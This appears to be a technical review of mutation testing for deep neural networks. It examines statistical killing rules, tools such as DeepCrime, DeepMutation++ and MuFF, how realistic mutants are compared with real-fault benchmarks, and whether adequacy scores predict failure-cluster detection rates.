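Kim and colleagues removed a dropout layer from each of 20 separately trained MNIST networks. For 0.99 percent of the training images, or nearly 600, some of the networks were right and others were wrong. Because removing dropout does not change a trained network's predictions, all of this disagreement came from training. Under the any-input rule, one such image would be enough to kill a network that has no defect.

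Comparing the accuracy of one original with that of one mutant has the same problem. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST network 200 times. Its accuracy averaged 99.15 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. If a single mutant scores 99.05 percent, the defect may have lowered its accuracy, or the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

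### Statistical killing

In 2020, Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed training several copies of the original model and several of the mutant (20 of each in their experiments), then measuring the accuracy of every copy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference in accuracy between the two groups is statistically significant and the effect size is not negligible.

DeepCrime uses this rule with a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5, measured by Cohen's d:

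d = (mean accuracy of the originals − mean accuracy of the mutants) / (pooled standard deviation)

The example below takes the original's mean and standard deviation from Tambon and colleagues and uses invented figures for two mutants. The p-values come from a t-test, whereas DeepCrime uses a generalised linear model.

| Network, 20 copies | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | d | p | Result |
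|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.15 | 0.06 | | | |
| Mutant A | 99.05 | 0.08 | 1.41 | below 0.001 | killed |
| Mutant B | 99.13 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.30 | survives |

Under a t-test, the minimum effect size starts to matter above roughly 30 copies of each network. With 20 copies, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.64, which already exceeds the minimum. With 200 copies and the same means, mutant B would have a p-value of about 0.001, but it would still survive because d would still be 0.33.

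This rule can also break the condition that adding tests never lowers the score. Suppose the mutants get 10 fewer images right than the originals on average, and the number of correct images has a standard deviation of 7 in each group. Then d is 1.43 and the test set kills the mutant. The tester adds many ambiguous images on which originals and mutants do equally well on average, but the number correct has a standard deviation of 25 in each group. If results on the old and new images vary independently, the combined standard deviation is about 26, d falls to 0.39, and the mutant survives the larger test set.

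DeepCrime computes a separate score for each mutation operator:

score = (settings killed by both the test set and the training data) / (settings killed by the training data)

*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the training data kill every mutant with at least 10 percent of the data removed, while the test set kills only those with at least 25 percent removed. The largest possible setting is 99 percent, so the score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10), or 0.83. For an operator with a list of options, a test set that kills three of the four options killed by the training data scores 0.75. The overall score is the average across operators.

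### The killing probability of one input

Statistical killing gives a verdict on a whole test set. To find out which inputs expose a mutant, a tester can estimate a killing probability for each one. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, write it as follows for n pairs of original and mutant networks:

killing probability of an input = (number of pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong) / n

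Suppose there are five pairs. In three of them the original is right and the mutant is wrong, in one both are right, and in one both are wrong. The killing probability is 3/5.

An ambiguous image can have a killing probability above zero even if the mutant has no defect. If every trained copy has an 80 percent chance of classifying the image correctly, the copy used as the original will be right and the copy used as the mutant wrong in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, of pairs. A tester therefore needs the killing probability for unmutated copies as a baseline. The number of pairs limits the precision of the estimate. Ahmed and colleagues trained five copies of each network to compare mutants with real faults, so their estimates can only be multiples of 0.2.

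### How much the verdict depends on the trained copies

Even with 20 copies, the result of a statistical test depends on which 20 the tester trains. To measure this, Tambon and colleagues used their 200 MNIST networks and trained 200 mutants for each of five amounts of missing training data. They repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied DeepCrime's test. As a control, they compared originals with other originals.

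| Training data removed | Share of draws in which the test killed the mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Tambon and colleagues count the 6 percent for undamaged networks against the test, but it is close to the false positive rate that a 5 percent significance level allows. The results for moderate damage are more of a problem, because two testers who each trained their own networks would disagree about half the time on whether the mutant with 9.29 percent of the data removed was killed.

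These disagreements also affect DeepCrime's search for the mildest killable setting, which assumes that greater damage is easier to detect. With the networks that DeepCrime's developers published, the test killed the mutant with 9.29 percent of the data removed but not the one with 12.38 percent removed. One unlucky result like this could permanently send the search into the wrong half of the range.

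Tambon and colleagues propose estimating how likely the test is to kill a mutant, instead of relying on one verdict:

1. Draw 20 originals and 20 mutants at random from the trained copies, apply DeepCrime's test, and repeat this 100 times.
2. If the test killed the mutant k times, use the distribution Beta(1 + k, 101 − k) to represent the plausible values of the killing chance.
3. Repeat the first two steps on 100 random resamples of the trained copies and average the distributions. This allows for the fact that the trained copies are themselves only a sample.
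4. Measure how far the averaged distribution is from that of a mutant the test never kills, and divide this by its distance from that of a mutant the test always kills.

A ratio above 1 means the mutant is closer to a mutant that is always killed. The ratio was 1.00 with either 9.29 or 12.38 percent of the data removed, so the method treats these two mutants alike. It was 1.05 with 18.57 percent removed and above 2 with 30.93 percent. Tambon and colleagues suggest a cautious cutoff of 1.15, under which only the mutant with 30.93 percent removed counts as killed.

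The ratio is coarse because it relies on the Hellinger distance, which is close to its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions barely overlap, however far apart they are. A mutant that the test kills in 85 percent of draws therefore gets almost the same ratio as one it kills in 45 percent. The estimated chance of killing a mutant is easier to interpret.

The main drawback is having to train 200 copies instead of 20. At the speed Kim and colleagues measured for DeepCrime, training 200 copies of a single gaze-direction mutant would take about two and a half days. Tambon and colleagues found that the remaining error was fairly small with 190 copies, and say that fewer may be enough in some cases. A tester who can train 200 copies could also just calculate Cohen's d from all of them. Its margin of error would be about 0.2 in either direction, compared with about 0.6 for 20 copies, so the ordinary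 test would be much more stable.

### Sensitivity to weak and strong test sets

Researchers often judge mutants by whether they separate a weak test set from a strong one:

sensitivity = (score of the strong set − score of the weak set) / (score of the strong set)

If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75. Scores of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same result, so high sensitivity doesn't mean that the strong set kills many mutants.

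The strong set is normally the dataset's original test set. For classifiers, researchers make the weak set by keeping only the inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. In Riccio and colleagues' version for MNIST, this leaves 4,813 of the 10,000 images.

Jahangirova and Tonella's 2020 study compared mutation scores with neuron coverage and surprise coverage. According to Riccio and colleagues, mutation scores were better at separating weak test sets from strong ones. But low-confidence inputs tend to lie near the class boundary, where inputs usually kill the most mutants. Removing low-confidence inputs from a test set is almost certain to lower its mutation score, while the remaining images may still activate most of the neurons. The comparison would be more convincing if it included test sets that are weak in other ways, such as Dola and colleagues' set of left-slanting digits,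 which killed every mutant.

Humbatova and colleagues used the same approach to compare DeepCrime with DeepMutation++ and found that DeepCrime was more sensitive. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Humbatova's team attributed the difference to DeepCrime's operators, which imitate real faults and act before training, so the faults can influence what the network learns.

Kim and colleagues later compared both tools with MuFF, which weakens connections in a trained network. The table gives the average sensitivity of each tool's operators, in percent:

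| Network's task | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime | MuFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.87 | 84.64 | 100 |
| Speaker identification | 6.81 | 46.89 | 91.52 |
| Gaze direction | 0.87 | 26.33 | 28.92 |
| Steering angle | 40.04 | 50.00 | 88.75 |

MuFF's success casts doubt on both explanations for DeepCrime's advantage, because MuFF's operators do not imitate real faults and act after training. Kim and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of DeepMutation++ to changes so drastic that almost any test set can detect them. MuFF can adjust the severity of its changes much more finely, and this seems to matter more than whether mutation happens before or after training.

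DeepCrime's operators differ greatly in sensitivity, which the averages do not show. On MNIST, eight of the 14 operators with a result had a sensitivity of 100 percent, while the one that makes two classes overlap scored 0. The averages also leave out operators that did not apply to a network or produced no mutant that was both stable and killable. For gaze direction, this left only three operators. One of these, a lower learning rate, reached 51 percent, more than either of MuFF's operators (19 and 39 percent). A tester who is able to retrain the network could therefore do as well as MuFF in some cases by choosing the right DeepCrime operators.

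### Generating inputs to kill surviving mutants

When a mutant survives, the tester has to find an input that kills it. Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis to generate such inputs automatically. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a group of inputs and keeps the most promising ones.

DeepMetis changes the parameters used to draw an image, because editing pixels directly often produces unrealistic images. For a digit, it moves one of the points that define the digit's curves. For the gaze network, it changes the settings of a program that draws eyes, such as the angle of the head or the lighting. The search favours inputs that cause, or nearly cause, errors in several copies of the mutant and that differ from inputs already found. It saves an input if the original network gets it right and at least one copy of the mutant gets it wrong.

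The DeepMetis evaluation used MNIST and the gaze network. The original test sets were already strong, with an overall mutation score of 100 percent for MNIST, so the evaluation started from weak ones. The targets were 12 MNIST mutants and 10 gaze mutants that the training data killed but the weak test sets did not, and the search ran ten times for each. DeepMetis was compared with two other generators, DeepJanus and DLFuzz. DeepJanus looks for inputs at the boundary where a network starts to fail, and DLFuzz alters pixels to increase neuron coverage and cause errors.

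| Tests | Mutation score, MNIST | Inputs added | Mutation score, gaze | Inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak set | 2% | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| + DeepMetis | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
| + DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |
| + DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | not applicable | |

The scores and numbers of inputs are averages per mutant. Nineteen images can make such a difference on MNIST because the weak set contains only images that the network classifies with full confidence. The original networks make almost no errors on these images, so their accuracy barely varies. A few images that only the mutants get wrong are therefore enough for a significant difference.

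DLFuzz did nearly as well as DeepMetis on MNIST, and their results differed significantly for only two of the 12 mutants. But with DLFuzz, someone would have to label almost five times as many images. DeepMetis has a clearer advantage over DeepJanus on the gaze network.

The score also depends on how many mutant copies guide the search. For the gaze network, it was 40 percent with one copy, 68 percent with five or ten, and 63 percent with 20. On MNIST, it varied only from 86 to 89 percent. Riccio and colleagues recommend five copies, because using more took longer without improving the average score.

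They also tested whether the new inputs could reveal a fault the search had not targeted. They set one mutant aside, generated inputs for mutants from the other operators, and checked whether the enlarged test set killed the mutant they had set aside. It did in 82 percent of runs (90 percent on MNIST and 71 percent on the gaze network).

For the gaze network, this meant adding about 4,600 images to a weak test set of 4,000. Riccio and colleagues did not add the same number of ordinary images for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger test set. The MNIST result is stronger because they added only about 110 images to 4,813. However, DeepCrime made all the mutants in this experiment, so the results are weaker evidence about developers' real mistakes.

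### What counts as the program

In ordinary mutation testing, the tool changes the program and leaves the tests unchanged. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that the distinction between program and tests has become unclear for neural networks. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes them. Here the training data are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained network is the program.

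If training data play the role of tests, an operator that changes their labels alters the tests instead of the program. Retraining on the wrong labels then shows whether the original data produce a better network, not whether the test set is good. Operators that change the training code are ambiguous, according to Panichella and Liem, because this code could be either the program or a specification for it. Only post-training operators clearly fit the traditional definition.

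Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble their mistakes. Post-training operators don't fit this assumption, because a training algorithm would never suddenly duplicate a layer or swap an activation function. The operators that best fit the definition are therefore among the least realistic. It is also unclear what a nearly correct network would be, since a perfect fit to the training data usually indicates overfitting.

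Some important human mistakes are not small changes either. If a team collects a biased dataset, every example may be correct, and no single altered label would reproduce the problem. Panichella and Liem ask researchers to state exactly what they are testing, keep the program separate from the tests, and work with machine learning experts to define realistic faults. They add that developers often replace a model instead of editing it, so black-box testing may make more sense.

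Tambon and colleagues reply that training data, unlike test data, determine what a network learns. Changing them therefore produces a different network, much as changing the source code produces a different program. This seems right for DeepCrime, since the test set under evaluation is separate from the training data and stays the same throughout, but it does not answer the complaint about realism.

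Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *D-Score*, take up a related complaint, that developers cannot tell from a mutation score why a test set is weak or learn much about the model. They use mutants to diagnose the model. They switch off the neurons for one region of the image at a time to see which regions contain the information needed for classification, then move the objects around to see where the network recognises them best. A mismatch between the two suggests that the network may fail when an object appears in an unusual place. Developers can use this to find something specific to fix, but not to judge whether their test set is adequate.

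Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give a more practical reply, arguing that a mutation score should be judged by whether it predicts how well a test set detects faults, however the operators are defined. By this standard, even unrealistic mutants could be useful for choosing between test sets. They would be less useful for improving a test set, because a tester can learn very little from a surviving mutant with a few shuffled weights about which real mistakes the tests would miss.

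## Whether mutants behave like real faults

A mutation score can predict how many faults a test set will find even if the mutants are unrealistic. Realism matters more when mutants stand in for developers' mistakes, as they do when researchers need faulty networks to test tools for locating or repairing faults. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), for example, compares fault localisation tools on only nine real faults and uses DeepCrime mutants for the rest of its benchmark. If mutants fail in ways that real mistakes don't, a tool could do well on mutants and badly on real faults.

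For ordinary software, there is good evidence that mutants can replace real faults. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs. To check whether this holds for neural networks, they needed a collection of real faults to compare with mutants.

### The shortage of real faults

In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) built defect4ML, a benchmark of 100 reproducible faults. They could reproduce 62 of the 1,777 GitHub bugs they checked (3.5 percent) and 38 of the 1,296 Stack Overflow posts (2.9 percent). The main obstacles were missing data and missing information about the required software versions. Most of the posts contained only a fragment of a program, which the researchers had to complete with default settings.

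These percentages make reproduction look somewhat harder than it is, because Morovati and colleagues also rejected bugs for other reasons, such as an outdated version of Python or a cause unrelated to machine learning.

A fault in a published benchmark may also differ from the one the developer reported. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five benchmarks. They set aside 185 as unsuitable, for instance because the source was missing or the reported fault was a how-to question. For the other 305, they checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data each matched the original report, and whether the training data was realistic. Only 47 of the 305, or 15.4 percent, met all four conditions.

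One failure came from a post about a digit classifier with 10 percent accuracy. The accepted answer corrected a single preprocessing mistake, which raised accuracy to 95 percent, but the fix in the DeepFD benchmark also changes two activation functions and the batch size. Another post listed some expected outputs to illustrate a problem, and the benchmark uses that list as its entire training set.

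Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the realistic faults. They did not apply the two data conditions to a benchmark of tensor-shape errors, where arrays have the wrong dimensions. This left 90 faults. They ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. They counted a fault that reduced performance as reproduced only if the worst fixed run was at least as good as the best faulty run and the difference was statistically significant. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults, or 54 percent.

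These figures come from the October 2026 revision. In the first version, Jahangirova and colleagues reproduced 86 of 165 faults, the 52 percent that Ahmed and colleagues cite. Neither percentage applies to the benchmarks as a whole, because most of the 490 faults never reached this stage.

The shortage has continued. Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, writes that software engineers still lack a public dataset of training runs with documented faults.

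DeepCrime's operators imitate real mistakes, but they cover only some of the faults in the benchmarks. Jahangirova and colleagues could build 62 of the 305 faults, or 20 percent, from these operators, even by combining several. DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, whereas 38 percent of the faults involve more than one. The 20 percent is low partly because 142 faults are from the tensor-shape benchmark, which DeepCrime was not designed to imitate, and another 21 are from a benchmark that uses a framework it does not support. Without these two benchmarks, the share rises to 43 percent.

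A mutant could still be a good substitute for a real fault without containing the same mistake, if it fails on the same inputs. Ahmed and colleagues measured this overlap in failures.

### Coupling and overlap

Their two measures use killing probabilities, the share of repeated trainings in which the original gets an input right and the mutant gets it wrong. They calculate the same probability for the real fault, with the developer's fixed version as the original. For each test input, they then take the smaller and the larger of the two probabilities:

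coupling strength = (sum of the smaller probabilities) / (sum of the mutant's probabilities)

intersection over union = (sum of the smaller probabilities) / (sum of the larger probabilities)

Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Intersection over union, or overlap, measures how similar the two are in both directions. Both range from 0 to 1. Here is an example with three test inputs:

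| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The coupling strength is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8, and the overlap is 0.8/2.4, or 0.33. Coupling is high because inputs that kill this mutant usually expose the fault too. But overlap is low, because the third input exposes only the fault and the second exposes the fault much more reliably than it kills the mutant. A tester who kept only the inputs that kill the mutant would discard the third one.

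Coupling can also be high simply because the real fault is severe. If the fault breaks the model on every input, all its killing probabilities are 1. The smaller probability is then always the mutant's own, so the top and bottom of the coupling formula are equal, and any mutant killed by at least one input has a coupling of 1. In the example, coupling would rise from 0.8 to 1 for the same mutant, while overlap would stay at 0.33.

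A somewhat less severe fault can also have a coupling of 1, because coupling is 1 whenever every input exposes the fault at least as reliably as it kills the mutant. Ahmed and colleagues report several faults with high coupling and low overlap, particularly for post-training mutants. One appears to be the digit classifier that started at 10 percent accuracy, since the dataset and combination of changes are the same.

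### DeepCrime against DeepMutation++

Ahmed and colleagues selected 86 reproducible faults from four datasets: 67 faulty programs from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, and 19 sets of training data from CleanML with flaws such as missing values, duplicates and outliers. They left out faults that crash the program, tasks other than classification, and cases without test data.

CleanML offers several ways to clean each dataset but no definitive corrected version. Ahmed and colleagues trained a small network of their own on each cleaned version and treated the version that gave the best performance as the fix. These 19 faults are therefore real data problems, but not mistakes a developer made while building a particular network.

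For each of the 86 faults, they trained the faulty model, the fixed model and DeepCrime's mutants of the fixed model five times each. They also made post-training mutants with DeepMutation++ in two settings. In the default setting, they applied each operator five times to every trained copy of the fixed model. In the varied setting, they applied each operator once at each of five strengths, from 1 percent to 100 percent of the neurons or weights.

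They then compared the median coupling and overlap of the three groups of mutants. The table gives the number of faults for which DeepCrime's pre-training mutants had the highest median:

| Source | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

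In the default setting, DeepMutation++ had the highest coupling for 9 faults and the highest overlap for 1. In the varied setting, it had the highest coupling for 21 faults and the highest overlap for 21.

A statistical test on the medians also favoured DeepCrime over both settings, with p-values below 0.001. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means DeepCrime led on every fault, its advantage in coupling was 0.76 over the default setting and 0.47 over the varied one. For overlap, the figures were 0.85 and 0.62.

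DeepCrime's mutants were thus more realistic than those of DeepMutation++, but still not very realistic. Most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median overlap ranged from about 0.15 for changing the starting weights to 0.25 for changing the dropout rate. No DeepMutation++ operator reached 0.20. If 100 inputs always expose a mutant and 100 always expose a real fault, an overlap of 0.25 means that 40 inputs expose both, and an overlap of 0.15 means that about 26 do.

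The flawed datasets from CleanML were especially hard to imitate. Overlap stayed below 0.4 for all of them but came close to 1 for some mutants of the faulty programs. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that mutation tools need better operators for data problems such as duplicates and missing values.

The study compares two tools, so its results may not apply to every pre-training or post-training method. It omits MuFF, which has only two operators. However, MuFF's milder changes separated weak test sets from strong ones much better than those of DeepMutation++.

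### Ties, repeated faults and retraining

When groups tied for the highest median, Ahmed and colleagues counted the fault as a win for pre-training mutants. Their reason was that DeepCrime more often produced individual mutants with very high coupling. But some of the wins then come from the tie-breaking rule rather than from a higher median. For example, a very severe fault can give all three groups a coupling of 1 and still count as a win for DeepCrime.

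Ties can also happen at zero. For seven faults, both measures were close to zero, often because the network's task was so easy that nearly every mutant still had perfect accuracy. In one case, even the faulty model had perfect accuracy. If all seven were ties counted as wins for DeepCrime, removing them would still leave it ahead on 49 of 79 faults (62 percent) for coupling and 57 of 79 (72 percent) for overlap, so ties at zero can't explain the overall result. The statistical test also gives some reassurance, because it uses the medians rather than the number of wins.

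Ahmed and colleagues argue that medians understate DeepCrime's realism, since its best mutants often match a fault closely even when DeepMutation++ has the higher median. These close matches are useful to a researcher who already has the real fault and can identify the closest mutant, but a tester looking for unknown faults can't tell which mutant that is.

A more serious problem is that the 86 faults are not independent. DeepFD took 34 of its 52 faults from the same posts and code changes as DeepLocalize, and defect4ML took 18 of its 100 from DeepLocalize's dataset. The 86 faults seem to include some of these repeats. For instance, all three sources contribute a fault in a 16-layer network trained on 979 examples. The statistical test counts each repeat as separate evidence, which makes its p-values too small.

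Some of the faults may not be faithful copies of the originals either. Jahangirova and colleagues found only 42 faults in these three benchmarks that met all four of their conditions. Ahmed and colleagues used 67, so at least 25 of theirs are not among those 42. Their selection also includes networks trained on as few as 13 examples, which are hardly representative of those that companies release.

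Training each model only five times makes overlap look lower than it is. Suppose a mutant and a real fault each have a true killing probability of 0.5 on every input, so their true overlap is 1. With five independent trainings of each, their estimated probabilities would often differ by chance, and the measured overlap would be about 0.61. With 20 trainings, it would be about 0.78. Inputs that always or never expose the fault don't cause this problem. The true overlap between DeepCrime's mutants and real faults is therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured 0.15 to 0.25, but it is hard to say by how much.

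Retraining may also explain part of DeepCrime's lead. The faulty models and DeepCrime's mutants both come from new training runs, so both may fail on ambiguous images that any new copy of the network could get wrong. DeepMutation++ alters the trained original directly, so its mutants don't share this source of error. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds to limit variation between training runs, but a change to the data or code can still cause it.

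A fairly simple control would be to retrain the fixed model with new seeds and no mutation, then measure its overlap with each fault. If the overlap were close to that of DeepCrime's mutants, most of their apparent realism would come from retraining. There is some reason to suspect such an effect, because one of the three operators with the highest coupling removes the validation data, which often makes little difference to what a network learns.

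### Selecting fewer mutants

DeepCrime's mutants are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth training. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, kept the types of mutant that were most often both realistic and hard to kill. They measured realism by overlap with the real fault, and resistance to killing as follows:

resistance = (1 − mutant's average killing probability) × (1 − average reach of the inputs that kill it)

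The reach of an input is its average killing probability across all the mutants. When reach is averaged over the inputs that kill a particular mutant, inputs more likely to kill it count for more. Suppose two mutants each have an average killing probability of 0.1. If the inputs that kill the first have an average reach of 0.4, its resistance is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If the inputs that kill the second have an average reach of 0.8, its resistance is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The first mutant is more useful because it requires more specialised tests. A mutant that no input kills gets a score of 0.

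Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues used the 62 faults from CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize to choose the mutants and held back the 24 from defect4ML to test the choice. They grouped similar operator settings into 123 families, such as removing 5 to 15 percent of the training data. They kept a family if at least a quarter of its mutants were at or above the median for both resistance and realism, which left 51 families.

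This is a lenient standard. They found that the two qualities were largely independent, so about a quarter of all mutants would be above both medians by chance. The rule also removed every setting for changing the number of passes through the data and for training without batches. Both operators were among the four with the highest overlap in the earlier study, so the rule must have removed some fairly realistic mutants because they were too easy to kill.

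On the held-out faults, the selection reduced the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, a cut of 55.6 percent. With five trainings per mutant, this saves about 13,700 training runs. Median resistance and realism barely changed, and the share of mutants that were high on both rose from 22.1 to 26.6 percent. The table compares this with the expected result of choosing 2,194 mutants at random:

| | All mutants | Selected mutants | Random choice |
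|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mutants | 4,939 | 2,194 | 2,194 |
| High on both qualities | 22.1% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Number high on both | about 1,090 | about 580 | about 480 |

The selection preserved the quality of a typical mutant but lost nearly half of the mutants that were both resistant and realistic. A random choice would also have left the medians about the same, so the method's benefit is that it kept 100 or so more good mutants than a random choice would have. This is a modest gain for a method that needs a collection of real faults to set up.

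Selective mutation in ordinary software aims to keep a smaller set of mutants on which test sets score much as they would on the full set. Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues evaluated the mutants' own qualities instead, so their results don't show whether a test set that kills the 2,194 selected mutants would also kill most of the 2,745 discarded ones. The held-out faults were also not entirely new, because some of defect4ML's faults came from DeepLocalize, one of the datasets they used to select the mutants.

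## Whether adequacy scores predict the faults a test set finds

Test sets with higher adequacy scores should find more faults, whatever the measure is based on. There are too few reproducible real faults to check this directly, so researchers often count failure clusters (groups of similar mispredictions) instead.

### From mispredictions to a detection rate

The usual way of building these clusters comes from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. It has five steps:

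1. Run the network on its training and test images, and collect all the images it gets wrong.
2. Pass these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, to get 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. Add two more numbers for the true class and the predicted class.
3. Compress the 514 numbers into fewer with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
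4. Find dense groups of images with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a cluster, and the method discards images that lie outside every group.
5. Repeat the previous two steps with different settings, and keep the settings that give the most compact and clearly separated clusters.

The fault detection rate of a test set follows directly:

fault detection rate = (number of clusters from which the test set contains at least one input) / (total number of clusters)

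Forty images from one cluster therefore count no more than one. But a cluster of five images counts as much as a cluster of 500, so a high rate doesn't mean the test set has found the most common failures.

Later work on finding failures, including *DeepGD* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026), counts faults in the same way.

### Whether a cluster is one fault

Aghababaeyan and colleagues' main evidence is the retraining experiment, in which adding part of a cluster to the training data helped much more with the rest of that cluster than with other clusters. Many clusters had too few images to retrain on, so they could run it only on the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks, and the result may not hold for smaller clusters.

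Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, for six networks that did tasks such as detecting drowsy drivers or children left in cars. They then tried 99 combinations of feature extraction, compression and clustering. The best combination used a pretrained network to extract features, UMAP to compress them and DBSCAN, a close relative of HDBSCAN, to cluster them. On average, 94.3 percent of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters captured 96.7 percent of the causes. The method also handled causes behind fewer than 10 percent of the failures.

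These are the results of the best methods out of 99, on causes that visibly change an image. Natural failures, such as an ambiguous digit, could be harder to separate. If the method split one cause among several clusters, the number of faults would be inflated without lowering either percentage.

In practice, some faults are probably split across several clusters. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 307 clusters for a small MNIST network, which seems too many for each to represent a separate reason for misreading a digit. The network made about 2,400 errors on its training data, so the clusters averaged at most eight images each. For one SVHN network, the average was below four.

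The class numbers added in the second step may contribute to this. They push the 4s that the network takes for 9s away from the 7s it takes for 1s, even if blur caused both errors. The fourth step instead lowers the count by removing isolated failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report relatively few of these, but they could include the rare failures that matter most for safety. The detection rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how varied a test set's failures are, but only a rough guide to how many causes they have.

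### Predicting the detection rate without labels

TEASMA, the method that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose, predicts a test set's detection rate before anyone labels the inputs. Testers can then pay for labels only once they have a test set that is likely to find most kinds of failure. It works as follows:

1. Cluster the network's errors on its training data, which already have labels.
2. Draw 300 random subsets of the training data at each of many sizes, until the detection rates run from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.
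3. Calculate the adequacy score and the detection rate of every subset.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the detection rate from the score. The options are a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts one value for each.
5. Calculate the score of the new test set with the same settings, and use the curve to predict its detection rate, with a margin of uncertainty.

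Each network needs its own curve for each measure. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried the method on eight dataset-network pairs. They compared mutation scores from DeepMutation++, which alters the trained network directly, with input distribution coverage (IDC) and the two forms of surprise coverage, DSC (based on distances) and LSC (based on likelihood).

Their mutant-class formula counts only inputs that the original network classifies correctly, and a tester can't identify those inputs without labels. For unlabelled test sets, they instead compare each mutant's prediction with the original network's.

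On the training subsets, most of the scores had an almost perfect rank correlation with the detection rate:

| Score | Rank correlation across the eight pairs |
|---|---|
| DSC | 0.99 to 1 |
| LSC | 0.99 to 1 |
| IDC | 0.99 to 1 |
| Mutant-class mutation score | 0.98 to 1 |
| Any-input mutation score | 0.45 to 0.92 |
| Average killing score | below 0.1 |

The rest of the study used the mutant-class score. The best curves for this score and the three coverage measures explained at least 98 percent of the variation in detection rates.

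The curves had very different shapes, though. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a detection rate of 0.2 for the VGG16 network on SVHN, but 0.8 for the network on Fashion-MNIST. Subsets that found nearly every cluster had a DSC below 0.4 on two networks and close to 1 on ImageNet. A company therefore can't set one pass mark, such as a mutation score of 0.8, for all its networks.

### Accuracy on the test data

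Abbasishahkoo and colleagues then drew subsets from each dataset's original test set and compared their predicted and actual detection rates. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large ones:

| Dataset and network | Clusters | Mutation score | DSC | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 307 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-8 | 354 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
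| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 191 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 512 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 607 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 590 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 718 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 3,118 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Published average | | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The eight errors for DSC actually average 0.16. With an error of 0.09, a test set with a predicted detection rate of 70 percent would typically have a true rate between 61 and 79 percent. The mutation score was the most accurate on six of the eight pairs, and its error never exceeded 0.12.

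LSC's predictions at this stage were far too low. Actual detection rates were about 1.5 to 8.3 times the predicted ones, depending on the network. For the mutation score, the ratios were 0.95 to 1.23. LSC had looked as good as any other measure on the training data, so a near-perfect correlation there doesn't guarantee that the curve will predict well on new inputs.

The predictions' margins of uncertainty are probably too narrow for the same reason. On MNIST, the mutation score's typical error was 0.03 on the training subsets, which suggests a 95 percent margin of about 0.06 either way. On the test subsets, the typical error was 0.12, so many of the true rates must have fallen outside that margin. The mutation score's predictions were too low on average for seven of the eight pairs. This is safer than predicting too high, because a tester who relied on them would add more tests than necessary.

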